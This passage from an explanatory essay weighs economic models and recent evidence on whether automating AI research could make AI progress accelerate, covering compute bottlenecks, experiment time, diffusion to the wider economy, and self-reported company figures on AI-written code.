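Here *λ* measures how much more progress a larger workforce makes at any one time, and *β*, as before, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With full automation, the effective number of researchers, *S*, is proportional to *A*, so the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*), and *r* is *λ*/*β*. Ho and Whitfill's estimates average 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*. At those values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months, so the progress made in a year at today's pace takes five weeks.

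A *λ* of 1.40 is odd because it means doubling the number of researchers immediately makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that *λ* is at most 1, since researchers duplicate one another's work. With *λ* at 1 and the same ratio of *λ* to *β*, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months, so the high *λ* affects the timing more than the conclusion. An *r* below 1 would change the conclusion, and the ranges don't rule that out.

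But automation could still matter a great deal if *r* were below 1. Suppose that *r* is 0.8 and that AI immediately makes research ten times faster. Progress then slows, but returns to its old pace only when software is 10,000 times better. If the doubling time before the speedup is the same 4.5 months, that improvement takes about two years, compared with five at the old pace.

A tenfold increase in research labour looks small next to the workforce that Chan and colleagues think AI could provide. They estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of a word), and that an AI uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a day. That is enough to do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems. How much this extra labour would speed up progress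 depends on what else research needs.

### Compute, experiments and the work left to people

AI researchers need computing power, or "compute", to test their ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out this objection with the formula that Hanson used to blend growth eras. If labour *L* and compute for experiments *K* have equal weight, research input is

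(½*L*^*ρ* + ½*K*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*).

When *ρ* is negative, research needs both labour and compute, and adding labour alone eventually achieves almost nothing. The table shows how much faster research would go if labour grew and compute stayed the same.

| Increase in AI labour | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = −0.2 | *ρ* = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.2 times | 2.8 times | 2.3 times |
| 1,000-fold | 32 times | 10 times | 3.8 times |
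| 1 million-fold | 1,000 times | 24 times | 4 times |
| Unlimited | No limit | 32 times | 4 times |

Forethought uses a *ρ* of −0.2 as an example and gives a limit of about 30 times. At that speed, a year of progress would take 12 days, so progress could still be extremely fast after a compute bottleneck stopped it accelerating. But with *ρ* at −0.5, even a million times as much labour would make research only four times faster. Nobody has a good estimate of *ρ* for AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that one attempt to use changes in the relative prices of labour and compute to infer how easily labour can replace compute was inconclusive.

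It also matters whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs, according to an Epoch estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. If a useful test needs 1% as much compute as the final runs, the compute used for experiments is enough for 900 tests. Better algorithms don't raise this number if the company uses them to train a better model with the same compute and then has to test new ideas at the new standard. If researchers can predict from small tests what works at full scale, compute limits them much less.

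Experiments also take time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that improvements feed back continuously in equations like the one above, whereas real developers have to train a system, test it and put it to work. He calls the time this takes the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, capability can't become infinite by any date, however large each improvement is. But if each generation took half as long as the last, even a constant gain from each would add up to infinity by a fixed date.

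Chan and colleagues say that training runs can now take three months or more, but developers can improve a model in smaller steps between runs, and more efficient training might shorten the runs. Ord's argument is a good reason to reject a literal infinity, which he thinks nobody in the field expects, but a much weaker reason to reject very fast growth. If software quality quadrupled every three months, it would improve 256-fold in a year even if the generation time stayed the same.

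Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. If people still have to do a tenth of the work, and it takes them as long as before, research can go at most ten times faster, even if AI does the rest instantly. Automating half of that tenth would raise the limit to 20 times. How much research speeds up therefore depends on how quickly AI takes over the last few tasks, and there is little evidence about which tasks those will be.

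Cunningham and colleagues think that AI will probably help much more with some parts of model training than with others, which would produce temporary growth spurts. If half the cost of training comes from a process that AI can improve, eliminating that cost would only double efficiency. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI to a robot that picks the low-hanging fruit in an orchard. Rapid early gains might then come from solving the easy problems, without showing that AI progress will keep accelerating.

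METR tested AI on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, costing $2,500, for each 1% gain, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. It then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each on improving an already highly optimised version. At the human rate, $10,000 would buy a gain of about 4%. The models made only small contributions, which suggests that AI couldn't yet replace the contest's best human researchers. But one contest is weak evidence about research on much larger models.

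### From better software to faster economic growth

Faster progress in software need not speed up the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that raise output. An AI can quickly check whether a program runs faster, but not whether a factory design is reliable. AI could therefore become superhuman at improving its own algorithms but remain much less useful elsewhere. Its skills might still carry over to other work, particularly if it discovered a way to learn new tasks from far fewer examples.

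So far there is little sign of faster growth in output. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms in the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a percentage point a year. Executives may be poor forecasters of a technology improving this fast, but their answers show how far the economy is from 30% growth.

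The economic loop could eventually relieve the shortage of compute. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two loops in one model. Better AI speeds up research in several fields, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result if automation spreads fast enough.

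In the simulation, growth can explode without AI taking over most of the economy's work. But the simulation starts from full automation of software research, which no company has achieved, so it isn't a forecast that growth will explode within six years. Automation would also have to spread fast enough, which is a demanding condition given how long firms and courts have taken to adapt to earlier technologies.

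Regulation and local opposition could slow the economic loop considerably. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from The Economist showing that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers cancelled projects worth $85 billion over three years. Such opposition would do much less to stop the software loop, which can run in existing data centres. To slow it, governments would have to regulate how companies use AI in their own research, which Chan and colleagues say existing reporting rules don't adequately cover. They recommend requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, and preparing ways to limit the pace.

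### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already improves research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or compute. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1.

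Algorithmic efficiency and research effort, which here includes compute for experiments, have each roughly tripled every year, so the return to research is taken to be 1. The response of capability to algorithms is about 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI. The response of research productivity to capability must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point must raise research productivity by at least about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

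They have no good measurement of this response, but they make a rough comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

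The fourfold figure is self-reported and probably too high. In an experiment with early-2025 tools, METR found that experienced programmers were slower with AI but believed it had made them faster. Engineering is also only part of research, so the true gain in research effort could be well under 9% a point. This supports Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the loop was not yet sustaining itself.

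Yet other published figures could reverse the conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would make the return to research about 2.1 and the threshold only 7%. Averaging over all 16 points may also hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each would have raised productivity by 19%. In a note for METR (2026), two of these researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

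### Fast, or getting faster?

AI companies publish figures on how much they use AI in their own research, as Anthropic does in *When AI builds itself*. All the figures in this table are self-reported.

| Company | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of approved code written by AI | Low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day | About eightfold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 |
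| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that AI does with only high-level supervision | 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Share of research compute used to run coding AI internally | 100-fold in six months, as reported in July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Daily AI spending by the median researcher | Almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August |

The spending figures come from an OpenAI chart described by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. He guesses that the steep rise after July began when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

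These figures show that AI is taking over research work very quickly, but not that research is producing results equally quickly. Eight times as many lines of code may not mean eight times as much progress, and higher spending on AI is an input to research rather than a measure of its results. The 26% share comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which used the company's own models as raters. If AI did 26% of the existing work instantly and the rest took people as long as before, research would go only 35% faster. The gain could be larger if AI also did useful work that nobody would otherwise have done.

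Anthropic's system card of September 2026 reports no sustained twofold acceleration that the company could attribute to AI. This finding is also self-reported, but it bears more directly on the question than the amount of code AI writes. A smaller speed-up, such as the 35% in the example, is still possible.

On Epoch's index, an outside measure of the results, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. Epoch later estimated a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024, and the gain from GPT-5 to Astra works out to about 16 points a year. There is therefore no clear sign that progress has sped up again since 2024.

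Ordinary growth in research inputs could explain this pace. Cunningham and colleagues report that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and that algorithmic efficiency has tripled. By their estimate of how the ECI responds, these two trends should add 16 to 18 points a year, slightly more than the index has gained. AI may well have helped improve the algorithms, but no extra AI-driven acceleration is needed to explain the total.

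AI could also speed up software research without speeding up overall progress. If compute stopped growing, the usual threefold improvement in algorithms would add only about seven points a year to the ECI. Algorithmic progress would have to become more than twice as fast just to keep the ECI rising at its present rate. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* similarly assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more compute. Its simulation holds compute constant, so it begins without that source of progress.

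METR's time horizons also show a speed-up around 2024. Chan and colleagues report that the doubling time has since fallen from about seven months to about three. More recent estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put it at around four months. It is hard to tell whether the doubling time is still shrinking, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" in May 2026. Above that level, METR's measurements might not distinguish steady growth from much faster growth.

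Small differences in the doubling time change forecasts greatly. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, a horizon that doubles every seven months would reach about six working weeks by mid-2028. Doubling every four months would bring it to about ten working months, and doubling every three months to about four working years. Chan and colleagues tentatively forecast that AI will be able to carry out months-long research projects by then, which requires only that the recent fast pace continue, without further acceleration.

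The writer Ramez Naam is sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he reads the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. His reading is worth weighing against the rapid growth in AI-written code, because a system can write far more code without getting better at the harder parts of research. But it doesn't rule out a later acceleration, because automating most of the tasks in a bottlenecked process may have little effect until AI can also do the few that remain.

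To detect an acceleration caused by AI, researchers would need to separate the effect of better software from that of more compute. If the ECI's yearly gain rose well above its recent 14 to 16 points without faster growth in compute, that would be good evidence. So would a steady gain after growth in compute had slowed. AI companies could make this test possible by publishing how much compute they use to train each model and how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the last of these.
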